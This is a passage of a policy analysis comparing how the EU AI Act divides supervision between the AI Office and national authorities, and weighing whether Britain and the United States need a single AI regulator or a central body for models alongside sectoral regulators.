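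### Getting information about a model

The AI Office has a separate duty to help when a national authority is investigating a high-risk system built on somebody else's model. The steps are:

1. The authority asks the system's provider for its documents and data.
2. If the answer depends on the model, the authority tries to obtain the missing information itself. It must make "all appropriate efforts".
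3. If that fails and it can't finish the investigation, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
4. The AI Office enforces access. It must supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the system breaks the rules, without delay and within 30 days at most.
5. The authority keeps the information confidential.

For high-risk systems, this arrangement gives national regulators a way to reach a model's provider that the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the NCUA lack, without giving thousands of inspectors direct access to OpenAI or Google.

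The authority still needs to know enough to ask specific questions, such as whether the provider replaced the model in March, or whether the provider's own tests found lower accuracy for applicants writing in a second language. It could ask the EU's scientific panel for help if the AI Office agreed. The AI Office also decides which information is relevant, so the authority may not know what it hasn't received.

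The procedure would help an exam regulator more than a legal one, because the Act treats software that marks exams as high-risk but not an AI research assistant in a law firm. The Act's category for justice covers only tools used by courts and similar bodies.

### Three products

A tenant in Dublin might ask ChatGPT about an eviction notice and get a wrong answer. OpenAI developed both the model and the chatbot, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Either fact would make the AI Office the supervisor. But a wrong answer about housing law isn't in itself a breach of the AI Act, since a chatbot that informs consumers isn't a high-risk system. OpenAI must tell the tenant that she is talking to AI, and presumably does. She is therefore hardly better off under the Act than the tenant in England.

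The Digital Services Act might do more for her, because it requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The Commission also enforces that law, but through a different team. Uuk describes an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, who recommends that this team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. The two teams may each see only part of a product's problems, even though both are in the Commission.

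Suppose a start-up in Spain builds a hiring tool on another company's model. Because the tool and the model have different providers, national authorities supervise the start-up and the employers who use its tool, while the AI Office supervises the model. From December 2027 the tool will be high-risk. The start-up and the model's supplier must then have a written agreement on the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reproduction of the amending law. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The start-up therefore has more leverage than a British law firm with a standard subscription, though it could still argue with its supplier for months about what it needs.

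If an employer adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants itself instead of using the start-up, the employer may count as the provider of a new high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then normally help the employer comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. This leaves a gap, because one sentence in the maker's terms could be enough to avoid the duty.

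Ownership can matter more than what the tool does in deciding who supervises it. If the model's supplier bought the start-up, supervision would pass from a Spanish authority to the AI Office on the day the deal closed, even though the software had not changed.

Suppose a bank uses an assistant built on another company's model. If the assistant assesses customers for loans, it is high-risk, and the national financial supervisor is responsible unless the country has chosen another authority. If it only answers questions about opening hours and card payments, it isn't high-risk, and a different authority may enforce the transparency rules, depending on how the country has divided the work. An assistant that does both could have two supervisors. The amendment's exception for financial institutions would matter only if the bank also developed its own general-purpose model.

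| Product | Who supervises the provider? | Who supervises the user? | Where does information about the model come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chatbot on its own model | AI Office | National authority | AI Office gets it directly |
| Start-up's hiring tool on another company's model | National authority | National authority | Start-up, then a request to the AI Office |
| Bank's loan assistant on another company's model | Usually the financial supervisor | Usually the financial supervisor | Bank or its supplier, then a request to the AI Office |

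A national authority does most of the oversight in two of the three cases. General-purpose AI has made the AI Office important, but most companies that build on these models don't develop them, so national authorities remain responsible for those companies' products.

### Four national designs

The Act leaves countries considerable freedom to organise this work. By default, product authorities keep their products and financial supervisors keep the banks, though a country may choose another authority if it ensures that they coordinate. For AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, a country must use its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. Countries have put quite different bodies at the centre:

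| Country | Central body | Type of body | What others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | AI office | New office alongside existing regulators | Existing regulators enforce the Act in their fields |
| Spain | Agency for the supervision of AI | New specialist agency | Other bodies cover what the draft law leaves out |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Existing regulator of several industries | Many other authorities keep their roles |
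| Italy | National cybersecurity agency | Existing technical agency | Financial supervisors cover their sector |

Ireland's arrangement is closest to Britain's, because it relies on regulators that already know their fields. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reported that the Irish AI office was due to open by August 2026. The office could serve as the shared pool that Britain lacks if it employs specialists whom other regulators can borrow, but it will be more like the DRCF if it mainly organises meetings.

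Spain's new agency would have the clearest focus on AI. According to CMS, the draft law would have it enforce the rules on most banned practices, on transparency, and on high-risk uses in biometrics, infrastructure, education, employment and essential services. A Spanish exam authority therefore wouldn't need its own software testers, but the agency would need people who understand exams.

Germany gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reports that the German law took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the deadline for naming authorities. A large existing regulator can use its lawyers, IT systems and experience of fining companies for the AI work from the first day, much as Ofcom could when it took on online safety.

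In a September 2025 law, Italy named its cybersecurity agency as the main market surveillance authority and a separate digital agency as the notifying authority. The cybersecurity agency should be able to read technical documents, but it will have to learn about the many harms the Act covers that aren't security problems, such as a hiring tool that marks down older applicants.

These descriptions don't show which countries have enough staff. The reports under Article 70 should contain the figures, but there appears to be no public EU-wide comparison of the authorities' AI staff. The Commission's estimate of 117 people covered only the systems whose oversight has now moved to Brussels. National authorities still oversee everything else, including nearly all the start-ups.

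*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules. A start-up with customers in Spain and Denmark has the same obligations in both countries, but in August it had a possible supervisor in only one.

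### How many people work at the AI Office?

The AI Office is much larger than any small sectoral regulator's technical team, but not very large for its job. It has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which is based on the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament. More than 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan put the unit with the new powers over models at 36 people in July. Ofcom has about 60 AI specialists for one country, although they spend much of their time on work unrelated to models.

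More staff should arrive in 2027. The Commission estimated that its new role would need 53 posts and planned to fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, which leaves 38 to add. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) then advertised about 40 jobs for 2027. These are probably mostly the same posts, so adding the figures together would exaggerate the growth.

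The advertised jobs depend on a budget that the EU had yet to agree. Some are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals rather than engineers. Applicants must be EU citizens and pass a standard multiple-choice recruitment test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. The amending regulation's preamble calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel", which is hard to reconcile with one-year contracts. An experienced model tester could find a longer, better-paid contract at an AI company without taking such a test.

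The AI Office has had trouble hiring before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that EU bureaucracy had held the office back, and that it had recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two hiring rounds. The office has over 100 responsibilities, or about four for each of those specialists.

The office has started to use its new powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, what effect these had in the EU and what the companies had changed. A national authority acting alone could hardly have got such answers, and it would have been wasteful for 27 authorities to ask separately.

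An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. If the AI Office hasn't checked a provider's claim, the information it forwards to national authorities within 30 days may be no more reliable than what the provider would have written to them directly.

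There has also been very little time to test the system. The rules for how the AI Office will run its cases against AI systems were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risks, commented on them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

### How expert are the national authorities?

Direct evidence is scarce. According to Uuk, a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the Act and that the technical knowledge for it was still being built up. Its only staff figure was for the AI Office. CMS's view that most authorities couldn't interpret source code is a lawyer's judgement, not a survey finding. At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, national representatives compared their experience of market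 surveillance and banned practices, so some have at least started work.

Late appointments are weak evidence of poor expertise. A government may miss a deadline because its ministries disagree about who should get the job. But an authority can't easily ask for money to hire people until it legally has the job. If it got the job in summer 2026, it would have less than 18 months to recruit a team before the high-risk rules applied, and 26 other countries would be looking for similar people.

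The amendment also allows the AI Office to appoint national experts to its own investigations, if their authority agrees, and to ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. Joint cases would be good training for a small authority's only AI specialist, but would leave the authority with nobody to answer questions about AI.

### Sandboxes

Every member state must set up an AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI* reports that the agreement on the amendment moved it to August 2027.

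National sandboxes can't admit products that only the AI Office supervises. The AI Office may open its own sandbox for those products, with priority for smaller companies. The Commission had proposed starting it in 2028. The Spanish start-up would go to a national sandbox, while a model developer with a new chatbot would go to the AI Office's.

The split could work well for small regulators. If a product in a national sandbox uses personal data or falls within another authority's remit, the relevant authority should help supervise it. An exam regulator could watch a marking tool being tested before any student's grade depended on it, while the sandbox's staff did the technical work. How often this happens will depend on which companies apply.

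### Was missing capacity a reason for the delay?

The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring, education and credit, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The regulation's preamble explains the change by citing "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities", along with late standards and guidance, as problems that would have made the original date costly and difficult to meet. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendment, had also listed delays in naming national authorities. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission blamed poor implementation by member states as well as companies' need for time to adapt.

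These explanations don't include a shortage of skilled staff at the authorities that did exist. The Commission's original plan would have let the high-risk rules start early, once enough standards and guidelines were ready to support companies. It didn't require national authorities to be ready, so the rules could have taken effect in a country where nobody was able to enforce them. The EU's legislators replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, which don't depend on the authorities' readiness either.

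Standards probably got more attention than inspectors because companies could have managed with a weak regulator but needed to know how to comply. Late standards also hurt small authorities, which need fewer experts to assess a hiring tool if they have a published test than if they have to invent their own.

The new dates give authorities more time and may also reduce their workload. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. When a product is built on a general-purpose model, a national authority will often be the first to decide whether a new version of the model counts as a significant change. If it does, a hiring tool on sale in November 2027 could lose its exemption within months. Otherwise, the tool could keep ranking applicants for years using a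 model that no authority has examined. To make that decision, the authority will need at least one person who understands what changed.

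## Would a single AI regulator do better than many sectoral ones?

The EU gave its AI Office responsibility for models and left most products to national authorities. Some politicians and campaigners in Britain and the United States want a new AI regulator. The most ambitious version would take AI away from the existing regulators, so a complaint about marking software would go to the AI regulator instead of Ofqual. A more modest version would add a central body and let Ofqual keep its powers. People call both "a single AI regulator", which makes it hard to tell how much they disagree.

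### What the UK committee asked for

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It wants an AI Bill that would ban some uses of AI and require advance approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. A new statutory regulator would write codes of practice, monitor harms, act as the central contact for people with concerns, and punish companies that break the rules. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 formal recommendations and adds that the regulator could take systems off the market.

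The committee's chair calls this a single regulator, but the committee's summary doesn't propose closing or shrinking any existing one. Ofqual would presumably carry on, and the two bodies would have to agree who decides what. For example, if the AI regulator's code allowed software to be the sole marker of an exam after an audit, an exam board would need to know whether Ofqual's ban on this still applied.

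The government's answer was due on 14 November. Three days later, campaigners including Big Brother Watch and Privacy International complained to the prime minister that it had not appeared. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) asks for an independent regulator with enough "capacity, power and resources" to hold companies to account. Well before the report, in a written answer of July 2025, the government said that existing regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

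### The case for one regulator

AI expertise is scarce, and a single body would use it more efficiently. If 13 regulators each hired five AI specialists, they would need 65 people and would compete with one another to recruit them. One body might manage with 30, who could cover for each other and would have more chances of promotion. At £100,000 each, the saving would be £3.5 million a year, but the bigger advantage is that 30 good people are easier to find than 65. The obvious places to recruit them are Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, so some of the gain would come from weakening public bodies that already have specialists.

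Products in many fields also use the same model. A single regulator would receive reports of invented court judgments, strange exam marks and wrongly refused insurance claims, and might notice that the products shared a model. It could do so only if companies reported faults and said which model they used. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's framework. Without mandatory reporting, a single regulator would know little more than the existing ones do.

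Some problems also fall between regulators' remits, such as the wrong advice the tenant got from a general chatbot. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that no regulator covers AI in recruitment or in much of the public sector. He presumably meant sectoral regulators, since data protection and equality law apply to both. But people often can't work out which law or regulator might help them. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, described an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He struggled to find any remedy except going to court, which he couldn't have afforded without the EHRC's support.

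A single point of contact would have helped the driver. It wouldn't have to be a regulator, because a shared complaints service could pass cases to the right body.

A regulator defined by a technology would also create a new gap for systems that fall just outside the definition. In February 2026 a peer asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for benefit fraud, which had produced discriminatory results. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he couldn't remember whether it was an AI model or "just a linear regression model", a much older statistical method. The difference hardly matters to a claimant who loses money, but it could determine whether an AI regulator had any power to help.

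The last argument for a single regulator is that one strong body could stand up to large companies. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that big technology firms have a reason to cooperate with Ofcom because they have staff and investments in Britain. A dedicated regulator with power to stop a release would presumably have even more influence. But the business committee points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. Some Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A British regulator could fine a company or restrict its service in Britain, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

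### An American argument for a new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they deal with new technology through laws written for other industries. They compare it to the "technical debt" that programmers take on when they ship code in a hurry, because the shortcuts make every later feature harder to build.

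Their main example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government could clearly influence the companies, but it was using a law meant for foreign trade, and outsiders had little way to judge whether its decisions were sound.

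Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. That is a much wider job than regulating AI, and the British equivalent would combine parts of the CMA, the ICO and the AI Security Institute. Their argument is strongest for the United States, where, they say, Congress never dealt with the problems of the search engines, app stores and cloud computing on which AI companies depend. Britain already has a data protection regulator, and Parliament gave the CMA new powers over large technology companies in 2024. Britain still has some regulatory debt, such as its list of reserved legal activities, which dates from 2007 and wasn't written with chatbots in mind.

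A new agency also wouldn't have to take work from the small regulators. An American technology regulator could examine a model's provider while the NCUA continued to inspect credit unions.

### Is AI like medicine?

Baroness Chakrabarti compared regulating AI to regulating medicines when she addressed Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC at the Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 4 February. She said the drugs industry is big business that can do enormous good and a lot of damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator.

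Breeze answered that if AI is like electricity, governments will mostly leave it to the regulators of the fields where its effects are greatest, but if it is more like pharmaceuticals, it may need something more specific. He called this an important debate and didn't choose a side. Three weeks later, Narayan told the committee that AI was "not medicine" and much more like the internet.

Medicines regulators approve a drug for named conditions and doses, after trials on patients who have those conditions. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. To approve one for marking essays, explaining eviction notices and summarising track inspections, a regulator would need a separate trial for each use, and the provider may not know that anyone uses the model for track inspections. AI companies also update models far more often than drug makers change a licensed medicine.

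Medicine doesn't have a single regulator either. In Britain the MHRA approves drugs, the General Medical Council regulates the doctors who prescribe them, and the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals in England. The MHRA doesn't discipline a doctor who gives an approved drug to the wrong patient. Chakrabarti's analogy is a good reason to have somebody check models before release, but not to make one body responsible for everything people do with them.

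### What the regulators wanted

None of the three regulators at the hearing asked for a single AI regulator. Breeze said Ofcom had a good grasp of its own sectors and, if there were a co-ordinating body, would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. He thought products such as therapy chatbots would take some sorting out. Stephenson said the government should first fund the existing regulators properly, including for joint work. William Malcolm of the ICO spoke only about the narrower question of approving products in advance. Computer Weekly summarised the hearing as a call for closer cooperation and more money. The claim that the regulators prefer a co-ordinating body therefore rests mostly on one conditional answer from Ofcom.

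Regulators also have an interest in the outcome. Ofcom has about 60 AI specialists and could lose many of them to a new body, along with some of its influence. An underfunded commission will naturally say that existing regulators should get the money first. These interests don't make either of them wrong. Stephenson accepted that there might be gaps and said that social security was less well regulated than healthcare. Her example was the tax authority's attempt to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the person hadn't left permanently.

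Stephenson also said that the government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before the 2025 Spending Review, and that nobody had done so with the EHRC. This supports her case for funding existing bodies, but ministers who neglect a small regulator's budget for years could also neglect a new AI regulator's budget once the publicity around its launch had faded.

Another of Breeze's answers helps the case for centralising. He thought four members was about right for the DRCF, partly because a larger group is harder to co-ordinate. If so, a forum can't expand to cover every field, and somebody else has to look after the regulators outside it.

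### What a new regulator would have to learn

Sector expertise is scarce, as AI skills are. Suppose a train operator uses software built on a general-purpose model to summarise track inspections, and the summary leaves out a cracked rail. An AI regulator could test how often the model drops important details. To judge the operator's conduct, it would also need to know how soon a crack like that becomes dangerous, whether the inspector should have reported it by phone, and whether the maintenance team normally reads the full report. The Office of Rail and Road already has people who know these things.

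The AI regulator could hire its own field experts. If it had 20 people to test models and three for each of 13 fields, the field experts would outnumber the testers by almost two to one. At £100,000 each, all 59 would cost £5.9 million a year, slightly more than the Legal Services Board's whole budget. Three people would be a poor replacement for Ofqual's exam staff, and Ofqual would need to keep those staff anyway to regulate everything else about exams.

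The two bodies' duties would then partly overlap. The Office of Rail and Road would investigate the missed crack as a safety failure, and the AI regulator would investigate the software. The operator might face two sets of questions and two penalties, or each regulator might leave the case to the other. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* reports that an official committee on public standards rejected a new AI regulator for this reason, since it would "inevitably overlap" with existing ones. That was before ChatGPT, when the typical AI product did one job in one field. The objection is now weaker for oversight of general-purpose models themselves, because there is currently little existing regulation to overlap with, but it still applies to the railway case.

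A single regulator would also take a long time to set up. In July 2024 the British government promised a law on the most powerful models, and it still has no bill. After a law passed, the regulator would need leaders, offices, procedures and staff before it could open its first case, and companies would probably challenge its early decisions in court.

### The Financial Services Authority

In May 1997 the British government decided to merge most financial regulation into a single body, which became the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA took over banking supervision from the Bank of England and replaced the separate regulators of investment firms and building societies, among others. The reasons were similar to those for a single AI regulator, because banks, insurers and investment companies had moved into one another's business and the larger groups answered to several supervisors.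 The FSA didn't have its full powers until December 2001, four and a half years after the decision.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was large and well staffed, but it still missed the problems at Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run in September 2007. The FSA's review, published in March 2008, found that it had assigned too few people to the bank and that managers hadn't checked the supervisors' work properly. The merger that created the FSA had put one organisation in charge of Northern Rock without ensuring that its staff paid enough attention to the bank. A single AI regulator might similarly spend most of its time on the newest models from the largest companies and very little on AI used to mark exams.

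In 2013 Parliament replaced the FSA with two main bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, and the FCA oversees how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Banks now answer to both. Britain had two large reorganisations in 16 years, and each took up time and attention that the regulators needed for supervision.

The FSA's failure isn't conclusive evidence against single regulators. The United States had several separate banking regulators in 2008 and did no better. Parliament also divided the FSA's work by kind of risk, roughly as the middle position on AI would, instead of going back to one regulator for each type of firm.

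### A central body for models

Under the middle position, a central body oversees the models and sectoral regulators oversee what people do with them, much as in the EU. Here is how three cases would go under each arrangement:

| Case | Existing regulators only | One AI regulator for everything | Central model regulator plus sectoral regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam software marks second-language students too low | Ofqual can restrict the exam board, but not question the model's provider | Can test the model, but needs examiners to judge the marks | Ofqual judges the marks and asks the central body about the model |
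| Law firm's assistant invents a court judgment | Solicitors Regulation Authority disciplines the firm | Can act against the supplier, but somebody must still decide whether the solicitor was careless | Each deals with the company it knows |
| General chatbot gives a tenant wrong advice | Nobody covers the quality of the advice | Can act if the law sets rules on accuracy | Nobody, unless the central body's rules cover accuracy |

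The arrangement works best in the exam case. Ofqual would find the unfair marks, and the central body would test whether the model or the exam board's instructions had caused them. If the model was at fault, the central body could make the provider fix it and warn the FCA and the Solicitors Regulation Authority. It would return the case to Ofqual if the instructions were at fault. Ofqual would need a right to ask for help, a deadline for the reply, and at least one person able to frame the question properly.

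The arrangement helps the tenant only if Parliament also makes the central body responsible for general chatbots that no sectoral regulator covers. That gap is probably the strongest argument for extending its remit beyond models. But the central body would then have to decide how accurate a chatbot must be about housing law, which is the kind of question the Legal Services Board is better placed to answer.

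Several British proposals would instead create a central body with authority to co-ordinate regulators. Lord Holmes argues in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now* that several regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all", and he wants a statutory AI Authority to bring them together and find the gaps. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a national centre that would convene the sector regulators, perhaps by leading the DRCF, and make sure they had enough resources. Either body would suit small regulators better than the present DRCF, because it could entitle them to a place. But a co-ordinator with no power over model providers couldn't get Ofqual the technical file.

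Britain already has the beginnings of a regulator for AI models in the AI Security Institute. Legal powers would secure the institute's access to models, but might reduce the voluntary cooperation that the business committee wants to protect. The committee's five recommended approaches include a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, but do not include a single regulator for all AI.

### The bills in Washington

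In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to a December article in Transformer. None is law. All three would set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they demand of developers:

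- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards;
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released;
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

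These proposals would leave nearly all oversight of everyday uses to existing agencies. The new regulator would look for dangerous capabilities, and a model without them can still judge loans badly, like the lending software that turned down good applicants at 50 credit unions. Transformer's account of the bills includes nothing that would let the NCUA inspect the software's supplier. A frontier regulator could help if it had to share its test results with smaller agencies and answer their technical questions. Adding that duty would cost Congress much less than creating a second new agency.

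Some companies would prefer an industry body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version would need the same support, so it couldn't replace a public regulator.

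### What other countries have done

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. About four in five of the bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. Of the 101 laws, guidelines and strategies examined, 25 were sectoral, and these contained 97 of the 382 individual provisions, about a quarter in each case.

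Most governments have given AI oversight to existing bodies, though many of these cover the whole economy rather than one sector. This doesn't show that existing regulators do it better, because extending an old mandate is quicker and cheaper than founding an agency, and only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues found that duties mostly fell on firms these regulators already supervised, such as banks and online platforms, and seldom on the companies that build the models. Outside the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

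The study contains little evidence about how well a single AI regulator would work, because hardly anyone has set up a body with real powers over models. Several governments have institutes that test models, but almost none of these institutes can act on their findings. Sectoral regulators can act, at least against firms in their own fields. Letting the institutes share test results with these regulators would be a cheap first step for a government that isn't ready to create a new one.
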